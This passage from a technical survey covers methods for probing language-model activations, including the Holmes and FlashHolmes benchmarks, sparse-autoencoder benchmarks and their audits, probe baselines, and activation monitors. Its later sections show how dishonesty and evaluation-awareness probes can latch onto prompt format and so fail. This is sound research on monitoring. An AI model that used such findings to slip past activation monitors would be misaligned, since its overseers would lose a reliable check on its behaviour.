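| Meaning | Tense of the main verb; number of the subject; number of the object; whether one word is a random replacement; whether two joined clauses have swapped places |

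Each task has 100,000 training sentences. The user supplies a function that turns sentences into vectors, and SentEval trains and tests the probes.

Conneau and colleagues reported the ten accuracies separately. Averaging them would mix very different scales, since guessing is right 0.1% of the time on the word task and 50% of the time on the six two-class tasks. Training the network in the earlier example to reproduce its input lowered its word score from 88.8% to 17.5%, which alone would lower a ten-task average by 7.1 points.

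### The survey behind Holmes

In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) searched about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023 for probing studies of language models. A keyword filter found 493 candidates. After reading these and adding some well-known work the filter had missed, they had 274 studies.

Together the studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but with little overlap. BERT had been tested on 72% of the tasks and RoBERTa, a similar model, on 42%. Only three models had been tested on more than 20%. Part of speech was the most popular task, yet researchers had used it on only 23% of the models. Someone who wanted to know which of two models encodes syntax better would often have found no study that tested both on the same data.

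Holmes brings much of this material into one format. It has 208 English datasets that cover 66 linguistic phenomena.

| Type | Datasets | Example of what the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | Whether the subject and verb agree |
| Syntax | 75 | The part of speech of a word |
| Semantics | 67 | Whether a noun refers to something animate |
| Reasoning | 19 | Whether a sentence contains a negation |
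| Discourse | 28 | Whether one sentence follows another |

The procedure is the same for every model. The software runs each text through the frozen model and takes the activations of the last layer. The probe receives the word's vector for a property of a word, and an average over the tokens for a property of a phrase or sentence. It is linear and trains for up to 20 passes with a fixed learning rate. The whole procedure runs with five random seeds. If a dataset has no official split, 70% of it goes to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing.

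Classification tasks are scored by macro F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number for each class, and macro F1 is the average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Tasks with numerical labels are scored by the correlation between predicted and true values.

### Rules for combining scores

Holmes ranks models by mean winning rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins:

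winning rate = wins over other models, summed over all datasets / (number of datasets × number of other models).

This avoids averaging F1 scores with correlations, and a very hard dataset counts as much as an easy one. But it ignores the size of each win, and it depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose four models have these scores:

| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average score | Winning rate, A and B only | Winning rate, all four |
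|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 33% | 78% |
| B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 67% | 67% |
| C | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | – | 44% |
| D | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 | – | 11% |

When A and B are the only models, B has the higher winning rate because it wins two of the three datasets, each by 0.02. A has the higher average because it wins the third by 0.25. Adding C and D gives A the higher winning rate as well, although the scores of A and B have not changed. A winning rate of 60% in one paper therefore cannot be compared with 60% in another paper that tested different models.

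The weight of each dataset also matters. If all 208 count equally, syntax has almost four times the weight of morphology. Also, 88 of the datasets come from BLiMP and Zorro, two collections of sentence pairs in which one sentence breaks a grammatical rule, so a model that is good at detecting broken rules gains on all 88. Averaging within each of the five types first, and then across them, would reduce this effect but give each of the 19 reasoning datasets more influence than each of the 75 syntax datasets.

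Waldis and colleagues found that no type dominated the overall ranking. The rankings for the five types had an average correlation of about 0.55, and the discourse ranking was the least similar to the others. Because the rankings partly differ, the five separate winning rates are more informative than the overall one.

### What Holmes found, and how reliable it is

Waldis and colleagues tested 59 models. FLAN-UL2, with 20 billion parameters, came first overall, but other models led on individual types. Larger models in the same family usually did better. Among models of up to 220 million parameters, encoders, which process text in both directions like BERT, had a winning rate of 52%, compared with 21% for decoders, which process text from left to right like GPT-2.

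Waldis and colleagues also compared 11 models that had been trained further to follow instructions with the seven pre-trained models they were based on. On average, this training raised the winning rate by 10 points for morphology and 5 for syntax, and lowered it by 3 for semantics. They conclude that such models get better at mimicking language than at understanding it. The evidence about understanding is weak, because the changes in semantics ranged from −13 to +6 points.

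Probing also gave a very different ranking from prompting. On the BLiMP tasks, the correlation between Holmes and HELM, a benchmark that scores models' answers to prompts, was only 0.05. Most of the prompted scores were below chance, so the models' trouble with the instructions may explain much of the difference.

Three figures support the reliability of the probes:

- The standard deviation across the five seeds averaged 0.02. For comparison, Waldis and colleagues cite 0.07 for the effect of rewording prompts.
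- Average selectivity was 0.31, measured only on models with 10 to 200 million parameters.
- Average compression was 1.9.

The compression figure is hard to interpret alone. In the earlier example of a property with a 90% majority class, class frequencies gave a compression of 2.1 without any probe.

Datasets with higher scores also tended to have higher selectivity and compression, with rank correlations of about 0.65. Waldis and colleagues take this as a reason to rely on the ordinary score. However, each point in that comparison is a dataset averaged over models, so the correlation shows that the metrics rank datasets similarly by difficulty. They could still rank the models differently.

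### FlashHolmes and rank resolution

Running Holmes on a model with 70 billion parameters takes about six GPU-days to extract the activations and two more days to train the probes. FlashHolmes, a reduced version, drops the 18 datasets that need a licence and keeps 1/32 of the training examples. This cuts the computation to about 3%, so the 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly six hours instead of eight days.

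Waldis and colleagues measured how much this changes the ranking using rank resolution, the largest change in rank to expect with 95% confidence when a model is tested on the reduced version instead of the full one. A value of 1 means that a model can be expected to move by at most one place.

| Share of training examples | Rank resolution |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | about 0.9 |
| 1/32 (FlashHolmes) | about 1.5 |
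| 1/512 | about 2.6 |

With a value of 1.5, a model that ranks tenth on FlashHolmes would probably rank between eighth and twelfth on Holmes. FlashHolmes can therefore separate the top of a list of 59 models from the middle, but it can't show which of two neighbouring models is better. The value also depends on how close the models are, because the same noise would change the ranks more in a list of small variants of one model.

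Rank resolution measures how closely the reduced version's ranking of models agrees with that of the full Holmes. If both versions share a choice that favours some models, both rankings will contain the same error and the rank resolution will still look good.

### Would another layer change the ranking?

Reading the last layer is one such shared choice. A decoder's last layer feeds the prediction of the next token, so information about the current word may be easier to read in earlier layers. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* gives some evidence for this. The researchers trained a probe at every layer of six decoders and used validation data to choose the best layer for each. The last layer was not chosen for any of the six. The chosen layers ranged from layer 8 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B to layer 10 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B.

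The last-layer rule may therefore understate what decoders encode. Decoders might still trail encoders if each model used its best layer, since encoders' middle layers may also beat their last ones. The grammaticality study tested no encoders. It also covered only grammaticality, a property of whole sentences, whereas the gap in Holmes was clearest for morphology and syntax, where many tasks concern single words.

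For single words, decoders have a disadvantage because their activation for a word cannot depend on later words at any layer. In "The old man the boats," for example, only the words after "man" show that it is a verb. Waldis and colleagues attribute the gap to this missing context. They also found that even Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters was less accurate and less consistent than BERT on the parts of speech of 20 very common words.

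Holmes soundly ranks models by what linear probes can extract from the last layer. To rank them by what a probe can extract from any layer, researchers would have to find the best layer of each encoder and decoder with the validation procedure described earlier. One pass through the model provides the activations of all layers, but the probes have to be trained again for each layer. For an 80-layer model that takes two days per layer, this would take 160 days. With the FlashHolmes training sets, it would take about five days, if the time shrinks in proportion to the data.

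The choice of layer matters less when the models share an architecture, because their layers can be matched directly. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used FlashHolmes to compare language models with compressed copies that have the same layers but store the weights in fewer bits. Compression lowered the scores for discourse, syntax and morphology, although most compressed models predicted people's brain activity about as well as the originals.

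### Sets that compare sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder's encoder turns an activation into the long list of mostly zeros described in the first section, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Researchers train the two together, hoping that each number in the list, called a latent, will correspond to one recognisable feature, such as French text.

Experiment sets for sparse autoencoders keep the language model fixed and vary the autoencoder. A common test, sparse probing, limits a linear probe to k latents. If a probe with k = 1 can detect French, the autoencoder represents that property in a single latent.

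The *SAE Probes Benchmark*, installed as the Python library sae-probes, packages the experiments that Kantamneni and colleagues ran in 2025 for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* It has 113 two-class datasets and three settings. The normal setting is the standard benchmark, the scarcity setting limits the number of training examples, and the imbalance setting makes one class much rarer than the other. The last two test whether latents help when labelled data is poor, where one might expect a ready-made feature to have an advantage over a probe that must learn its direction from the data.

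The library can also train ordinary probes on the original activations, using the same datasets and settings. This baseline is essential because Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on latents did worse than logistic regression on activations, even with scarce data. The library saves a separate results file for each dataset, so users still have to choose how to combine the results and report the method they used.

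*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) has eight metrics, which cover more than probing, and came with over 200 autoencoders of seven designs to compare on those metrics. It found that better scores on the older, simpler metrics did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders, which train several nested lists of latents at once, did slightly worse on the older metrics but much better at keeping different features apart. The maintainers later added sae-probes to the suite.

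### AxBench and RepBench

Other sets use the same data throughout and compare methods for reading a property from representations. Wu, Arora and colleagues built AxBench in 2025 to test methods for steering models and detecting concepts. In the detection track, each method scores texts for a given concept, and the metric is AUROC. Difference in means, which uses the direction between the average activations of texts with and without the concept, did better than sparse autoencoders.

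The concept data in AxBench are synthetic. In *RepBench* (July 2026), Li, Bai and colleagues object that a probe trained on such data may learn the style of the examples. They instead take their texts from existing public benchmarks. They went through 13,427 benchmark papers, noted what each benchmark is supposed to measure, and sorted the results into 182 categories. For the 94 categories that work with plain text, they gathered 44,387 texts from 337 datasets.

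Every category draws on at least two independent benchmarks, which allows leave-one-benchmark-out testing. The probe trains on all but one of a category's benchmarks and is tested on the remaining one. A probe that has learned one benchmark's layout should then do badly. With 12 language models and 94 categories, each method has 1,128 results:

| Method | Mean AUROC | Share of results in which it was best |
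|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.814 | 26% |
| Logistic regression | 0.808 | 46% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.764 | 16% |
| J-Lens, a method from 2026 | 0.662 | 12% |

Here, which method ranks first depends on how the results are combined. Difference in means has the highest average, but logistic regression is best almost twice as often. The averages differ by only 0.006, so researchers have little reason to prefer either method on this evidence.

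The table uses each method's best layer out of the four tested in each model. For Llama-3.1-8B, that was the last layer for difference in means and layer 8 for logistic regression. A standard set of experiments that fixes one layer can therefore favour one type of probe as well as one type of model. Picking the layer with the best reported score also slightly inflates all the results.

RepBench's labels are less precise than those in Holmes. It assigns each text to a category based on the benchmark the text came from, so an accurate probe for "formal mathematical reasoning" shows that the activations distinguish maths problems from other texts, but not whether the model can solve them. The same question about a favourite Vietnamese dish appears in both "cultural grounding and adaptation" and "cross lingual knowledge grounding", where the difference-in-means method has mean AUROCs of 0.61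 and 0.83 respectively. Before release, Li, Bai and colleagues reviewed 64 of the 378 matches between datasets and categories and removed 25.

Word choice explains much of the signal in the activations. One test split each category's benchmarks into two halves and tried to match the halves using their average activations. The best match was correct 12.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for random groups. Matching with word and word-pair counts, without a language model, reached 10.1%.

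In a similar test with 16 well-covered categories, using three benchmarks on each side instead of one raised the share of correct matches from 20.6% to 33.9%, and all 12 models improved. This is a good reason to collect several independent datasets for each property before adding more examples from the same source.

Two published steering experiments were also rerun with RepBench's general-purpose data in place of the data made for them. A probe for refusal worked almost equally well with either dataset. The direction found with RepBench data was somewhat less effective at changing the model's behaviour, producing the intended response on 82% to 91% of prompts, compared with 99% to 100% for the original direction.

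### An audit of SAEBench

Chanin (2026), who also worked on SAEBench, used three tests to audit six of its metrics. Chanin presented the audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, at the machine-learning conference ICML.

The first test measures noise by scoring the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two autoencoders scored once each must differ by at least

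2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the fact that five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

The second test scores autoencoders at snapshots throughout training. Scores should rise over time, and the differences between autoencoders should be larger than the fluctuations between snapshots. Chanin used four autoencoders with clearly different designs and four variants of the Matryoshka design, each variant trained with three seeds.

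The third test uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Because the features are known, Chanin could measure how well each of 35 autoencoders had recovered them and check whether the metrics ranked the autoencoders in the same order. Two of the six metrics need real text or a real language model, so Chanin could not include them in this test.

Two metrics failed. Both involve switching off latents by setting them to zero:

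- **Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR)** starts with a biased probe, for example one for profession trained on data in which every doctor is a man. It switches off the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP)** trains probes for several professions. It switches off the N latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more accuracy that probe loses than the others.

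With N = 500, both scores fell during training, so a partly trained autoencoder scored higher than the finished one. At the standard setting of N = 10, SCR still fell for two of the four designs, and a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation with true quality was 0.65 at N = 10 and −0.64 at N = 500. TPP's was about zero at N = 10.

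Sparse probing did best, especially the sae-probes version. The noise test shows one reason:

| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets (sae-probes), k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Chanin attributes the lower noise to the larger number of datasets and to choosing the probe's penalty by cross-validation. If errors on different datasets were independent and equally large, going from 5 datasets to 113 would reduce the noise by a factor of √(113/5), or about 4.8. The observed factor is nearly nine, so the cross-validation probably helped too.

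However, even sae-probes did not clearly separate the four Matryoshka variants. It detected a small real difference at k = 1 and k = 5, but the variants' scores overlapped once all three training seeds were included. At k = 16, a different variant scored highest for each seed. Low noise on one fixed autoencoder does not solve this problem, because retraining the same design also changes the score. If a researcher trains each variant only once, the ranking may reflect the seeds rather than the variants.

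Sparse probing scores also hit a ceiling. On the artificial data with k = 16, almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 at detecting single features, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Comparisons with random baselines also call for caution. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) reports a similar problem with another SAEBench metric, which tests how well a language model can describe what each latent responds to. Autoencoders scored about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones.

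### Auditing an experiment set

Researchers can adapt Chanin's tests to sets of probing experiments that compare language models, such as Holmes. The first four steps below require little more than the set itself, but the fifth requires models trained several times.

1. **Reproduce a published score.** Chanin's results for one public autoencoder were within 0.012 of the official ones on all but one of the scores compared. This step also exposes software problems. One SAEBench metric crashed under version 5.6.2 of the transformers library because it expected a layer to return a tuple, the same change that caused the silent bugs described earlier.

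2. **Measure the noise.** Run one model with several seeds and calculate the smallest reliable difference. If both models have five runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average in Holmes, the threshold for one dataset is 2.31 × 0.02 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.03. The winning rate counts smaller differences as full wins, so researchers should also check how often the winner on a dataset changes between seeds.

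3. **Add controls with a known place in the ranking.** Word counts and a network with random weights should come near the bottom. Damaged versions of a good model show which parts the score depends on. When Chanin shuffled an autoencoder's decoder, its sparse probing score stayed the same (0.857 against 0.858), because that test uses only the encoder. Artificial activations, in which the researcher controls how clearly a property is present, can provide a known order for probes of language models.

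4. **Follow a model through training.** Some developers publish snapshots of their models from different stages. If a score falls steadily while the model improves in other respects, researchers need an explanation before they use it to rank finished models. A fall is less conclusive here than for autoencoders, because a language model may store a property in a less accessible form as it learns.

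5. **Compare similar models trained with several seeds.** The difference between two designs should be larger than the difference between two training runs of the same design. Few groups can afford to retrain a large language model, but small models can show how much the scores vary.

6. **Change the choices that should not matter.** Recalculate the ranking with another combining rule, with each type of dataset left out in turn, and with a different layer. On Chanin's four different designs, SAEBench's metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.44 with one another. On the four Matryoshka variants it was 0.08, so the choice of metric largely determined the winner.

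A set can pass the first four steps and fail the last two, as sae-probes partly did. Such a set can still separate models that differ a lot, but a ranking of similar models would be misleading. Researchers can instead report groups of models whose scores differ by less than the smallest reliable difference.

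## Checking whether a result survives other settings and data

A probing study usually reports results for one type of probe, one amount of training data and one dataset. If other reasonable choices would have ranked the models differently, the ranking depends on these choices as well as on the models. Researchers can test for this by rerunning the study with other settings, comparing the probe with simpler predictors, and scoring it on data from another source.

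### Four classifiers and six training sizes

Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, wanted to probe sentence encoders in languages with little labelled data. They first used English to test how much the results depend on the type of probe and the amount of training data. They extended SentEval, which contains Conneau and colleagues' ten tasks, and tested seven encoders. Three were simple. One averaged word vectors, another combined their average, minimum and maximum, and the third was a recurrent network with random weights. The other four, InferSent, QuickThought, LASER and BERT, were trained.

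Six of the nine tasks came from SentEval. The three new tasks were to predict whether a sentence contains a passive, whether its subject and verb agree, and how far apart the subject and verb are. The probes were logistic regression, a multi-layer perceptron, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and naive Bayes (which treats each dimension as separate evidence). Each probe was trained on sets of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples, which makes 24 settings per task.

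To compare two settings, Eger and colleagues correlated the seven encoders' scores under one setting with their scores under the other, then averaged the correlations over the nine tasks. A correlation near 1 means the encoders compare with one another in nearly the same way under both settings.

| Probes compared | Lowest correlation for any two training sizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest with itself | 0.62 | 0.85 |
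| Perceptron with itself | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression with itself | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Naive Bayes with itself | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression and perceptron | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Perceptron and random forest | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Random forest and naive Bayes | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Perceptron and naive Bayes | −0.04 | 0.24 |
| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | −0.06 | 0.20 |

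Changing the training size usually matters less than changing the type of probe. The lowest averages are somewhat too low, because Eger and colleagues set a correlation to zero if its p-value was above 0.2. With only seven encoders, this sets any correlation weaker than about 0.55 to zero.

The sizes that agreed most with the others were 10,000 and 20,000, and those that agreed least were 2,000 and 100,000, SentEval's default. If the ranking shifts gradually as the data grow, sizes in the middle of the tested range will agree best with the rest, so this result does not show that 100,000 examples give a worse measurement than 10,000. A study that tested sizes from 10,000 to a million might have found 100,000 the most stable.

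To find the settings that best matched the majority, Eger and colleagues first identified, for each task, the ranking of the seven encoders that agreed most, on average, with the rankings from all the settings. They then added up each setting's rank correlations with these majority rankings across the nine tasks, ignoring correlations below 0.75, so the highest possible score was 9. Logistic regression with 10,000 examples scored highest (7.6), followed by logistic regression with 20,000 (7.3) and the random forest with 100,000 (7.2). Naive Bayes was the least stable.

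They call the high-scoring settings a "region of stability" and warn readers not to mistake it for a "region of truth", since settings can agree because they share an error. The majority ranking also depends on which probes the researchers included. Logistic regression and the perceptron behave alike, so including both shifts the majority ranking towards theirs. If the study had included three variants of naive Bayes, the majority might have favoured a different ranking.

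With the recommended setting, the English results did not hold in Turkish, Russian or Georgian. For most tasks, the encoders' scores in English correlated weakly or not at all with their scores in these languages. Scores correlated positively between all the languages only for the task of detecting swapped words. However, the data also changed with the language. One Turkish task had only 1,642 examples, and the word-content task used 30 words instead of 1,000. The study gives good reason to distrust an English ranking of encoders in another language, but it does not separate the effect of the language from that of the data.

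### How much data a comparison needs

Some disagreements between settings are only noise. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to estimate how many examples a comparison needs. The researcher runs a small pilot study and measures the gap d between the two accuracies. The training set should then be large enough to bring each probe within d/2 of the best accuracy it could reach. Their formula is

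n = 2 ln(2|F|/δ) / (d/2)²,

where |F| is the number of different probes that the computer can represent and δ, the accepted chance of failure, is 10⁻⁸. For a linear probe on 768 dimensions, they get roughly n = 384/d². A gap of 10 points requires about 38,000 training examples, and a gap of 2 points requires 960,000.

The formula's apparent guarantee does not hold, because it miscounts the possible probes. Zhu and colleagues multiply 2³², the number of values a weight can take, by the 769 weights. But each weight can vary independently, so the correct count is 2³² to the power of 769. With that count, a gap of 10 points would require nearly 14 million examples. The formula is better treated as a rule of thumb, supported by the simulations in the same paper.

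Those simulations measure power, the chance that a statistical test detects a real difference. The usual target is 0.8.

| Comparison | Gap in the pilots | Recommended training examples | Test examples needed for a power of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a damaged BERT, swapped words | 0.088–0.149 | 17,000–50,000 | 256 or fewer |
| BERT and GloVe word vectors, tense | 0.009–0.049 | 158,000–4.6 million | 4,096 |
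| Linear probe and perceptron on BERT, swapped words | 0.007–0.022 | 0.8–7.8 million | More than 16,384 |

The experiments used four training examples for each test example, so 4,096 test examples required 16,384 training examples. That is about a tenth of the smallest recommendation for the same comparison. Because the recommendation depends on the square of the gap, it also changes a lot with chance variation in the pilot. Zhu and colleagues regard the third comparison as "collapsed", meaning the two probes may not differ at all and more data would not help. They suggest repeating the pilot on other samples. If the gap stays very small or changes sign, the researcher should report a tie.

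### Small and large probes for speech

SUPERB, the main benchmark for speech models, uses one fixed probe for each task. *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023) tested nine speech models on seven tasks, first with probes like SUPERB's and then with different ones.

| Task | First probe (parameters) | Second probe (parameters) | Rank correlation |
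|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing read English (LibriSpeech) | BiLSTM (40 million) | Conformer (11 million) | 0.97 |
| Transcribing spontaneous English (Buckeye) | BiLSTM (40 million) | ContextNet (32 million) | 0.56 |
| Transcribing Welsh | BiLSTM (40 million) | Small dense network (2 million) | 0.62 |
| Transcribing Basque | BiLSTM (40 million) | Small dense network (2 million) | 0.15 |
| Verifying a speaker's identity | X-vectors (7 million) | ECAPA-TDNN (9 million) | 0.75 |
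| Recognising emotion | Linear (under 20,000) | ECAPA-TDNN (7 million) | 0.34 |
| Recognising what the user wants | Linear (under 20,000) | BiLSTM (42 million) | 0.66 |

The ranking was stable only for LibriSpeech, which most developers of speech models use during training or testing. The table does not isolate the effect of size, because the second probes all have a different design and several are also smaller. The last two tasks provide the clearest evidence about size.

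In a follow-up, *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023), the same group argues that small probes favour large models. On emotion recognition, the large version of each of four models beat its base version with linear probes, but the base version won for three of the four with a larger probe. On recognising the user's intent, the average difference between the versions shrank from 14.2 points with linear probes to 3.3 with the larger probe.

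Probes differ in accuracy partly because they use different layers. Every probe in these studies receives a weighted sum of all the layers and learns the weights. For emotion, the linear probes relied on a high layer, while the larger probe also used early ones. On four models, the linear probe averaged 67.5% accuracy. The larger probe averaged 68.6% when it had to use the linear probe's layer weights, and 73.3% with its own. Giving the linear probe the larger probe's weights did not help. Comparing two probes on the same layer can therefore hide most of the difference between them.

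Zaiem and colleagues also ran every probe on spectrograms, which show how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time and involve no speech model. For emotion, the models' average lead over spectrograms fell from 19 points with the linear probe to 7 with the larger one. The larger probe evidently does more of the processing itself, so a study of what information a model makes easy to extract should include the linear probe, and should report results from both if they rank the models differently.

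### Pooling and attention probes

The best way to combine tokens also varies with the data. McKenzie and colleagues got their worst results from the last token, but EleutherAI found that averaging mostly beat the last token on one collection of datasets and mostly lost to it on another. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while the maximum over tokens worked best for social and governance content.

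An attention probe learns how to weight the tokens, so it should be able to adapt. In EleutherAI's tests, attention probes with eight heads (eight separate sets of token weights) mostly beat probes on averages, but those with one head had mixed results. A last-token probe is a special case of an attention probe, yet attention probes were not clearly better on the datasets where last-token probes did well. Probes on averages also did better with LBFGS than with AdamW, two common training algorithms, so an apparent difference between pooling methods can come from the choice of optimiser.

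Attention probes may also need more balanced data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes monitors that represent each activation by its distances from 600 reference examples. With these representations, attention probes trained on unbalanced data did consistently worse than probes on averages. With ordinary activations, the two kinds of probe performed similarly. The paper suggests that positive examples were too rare for the attention probes to learn to focus on the relevant tokens.

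Two other pooling problems are easy to miss:

- **Training on one position and scoring others.** In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction fitted to last tokens lost accuracy when the researchers applied it to every token and took the maximum. They note that a direction fitted to all tokens might have worked better. *lmprobe*'s documentation suggests training on the last token and scoring every token for live monitoring, so users should test that combination before relying on it.
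- **Averaging over contrast pairs.** Some studies present a claim twice, ending once in "Yes" and once in "No", and probe the difference between the activations. In a left-to-right model, all the earlier tokens have identical activations in both versions. Averaging over L tokens and subtracting therefore gives the last-token difference divided by L, which adds only information about length. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed this on real activations. One type of probe still gained 0.022 AUROC from averaging, and that gain may reflect the length of the claims.

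### Few positive examples and synthetic data

The amount and origin of the training data can change a result as much as the choice of probe can. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* compares balanced training sets with sets that have a few positive examples and many negative ones. With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

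The benefit was less clear on new data. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.031. Someone running a monitor would probably care more about the recall.

The same study used a language model to write more positive examples. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes began to learn the language model's style.

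Checkervarty explains why some properties need much more synthetic data than others. Probes for high-stakes situations reached half their total improvement after a median of 22 examples, while probes for instruction-following needed 164. The difference mostly disappeared when the training examples were of the same kind as the test examples, such as refusals or contradictions of a supplied document. The probes then reached half their improvement after about 7 examples for high-stakes situations and 11 for instruction-following.

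How well a probe trained on one kind of example works on other kinds depends on what it is meant to detect. Probes trained on one kind of generated example and tested on the other kinds scored an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations and 0.80 for instruction-following. On real examples, the scores were 0.87 and 0.59. Researchers can test transfer between the kinds of examples in their own training data before deployment. If transfer is poor, they should collect more kinds of examples, since more of the same kind would help little.

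### Baselines that expose surface cues

A probe may score highly by using features of the text that have little to do with the property it is meant to detect. *lmprobe* includes baselines for detecting this and can run several with one command.

| Baseline | What it uses | What to suspect if it matches the probe |
|---|---|---|
| `majority`, `random` | No information about the text | The score reflects only class balance or chance |
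| `sentence_length` | Length of the text | One class has longer texts |
| `bow`, `tfidf` | Word counts, with or without extra weight for rare words | The classes differ in vocabulary or topic |
| `sentence_transformers` | Vectors from a separate text-embedding model | The signal is not specific to the probed model |
| `shuffled_labels` | Text with the labels in random order | An error in the split or the scoring |
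| `random_direction` | Position of the activation along a random direction | The classes differ along almost any direction |
| `pca` | Directions along which activations vary most | The property coincides with a large difference, such as topic or format |
| `layer_0` | Input embeddings | The tokens carry the signal before the network processes them |
| `perplexity` | The model's own token probabilities | The probe detects how predictable the text is |

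Each baseline only rules out the cue it can use. Word counts ignore order, for example, so a probe that beats them may still rely on layout or common phrases. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) therefore tests four baselines on unsafe prompts: single words, word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and text length. The character sequences did best, so the study compares the probe against them. It trains all four baselines on the same splits as the probe, which a fair comparison requires.

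The strength of the `layer_0` baseline depends on pooling. At layer 0, the last token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the text, so a last-token probe on a deeper layer would beat it easily. An average of all the input embeddings is a stronger baseline. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for information about a text's authorship, uses this average along with word and character sequences and 14 surface statistics.

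lmprobe lists `shuffled_labels` among its text baselines, so it may not test the activation probe at all. To do that, the researcher can shuffle the labels and rerun the whole probing procedure. *Represented but misread* shuffles them within each source group, which keeps the balance of labels in every group the same.

Random directions are a weak baseline. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), they had an AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer of six models. The average had to be close to 0.5, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative because it shows that few directions separate the classes. But a direction that detects layout or vocabulary would also beat random ones.

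### Untrained networks

lmprobe's list does not include a network with random weights, which tests whether the signal comes from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The researcher gives the network new random weights B times, trains a probe on each version, and calculates

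p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The test changed the interpretation of three experiments. On 1,000 film-review sentences, linear probes for sentiment did better than chance at every layer of BERT, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For part of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. For this comparison, the researchers kept the trained input embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the trained layers improved on this only slightly.

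Randomising all of a model's weights tests whether training made any difference, while randomising all but the embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything to the tokens' own vectors, so a paper should state which weights it randomised. If a probe does no better on the trained model than on the randomised one, the information may still be present, since random layers can pass on much of what the input already contains.

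### Format and context in evaluation-awareness probes

These baselines might all have missed the layout problem in the evaluation-awareness probes described earlier. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* exposed it by varying whether a prompt is a test independently of whether it is formatted like one.

The study trained a standard probe on benchmark questions, labelled as tests, and the opening messages of real chats, labelled as ordinary use. To cover the missing combinations of source and style, it took casual opening lines from a dialogue benchmark and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite real chat messages as benchmark questions. It then trained a second probe on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

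| Prompts | Source | Standard probe (%) | Probe trained on all four groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Tests in casual format | MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary use in casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary use in benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe is nearly perfect on the two groups it trained on, so ordinary cross-validation would not have exposed the problem.

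The study ruled out several other explanations. The benchmark questions were originally longer than the chat messages (medians of 248 and 113 characters), so the researcher selected messages with a matching distribution of lengths. Rewriting messages in a formal tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. Some rewritten questions accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the share labelled as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%.

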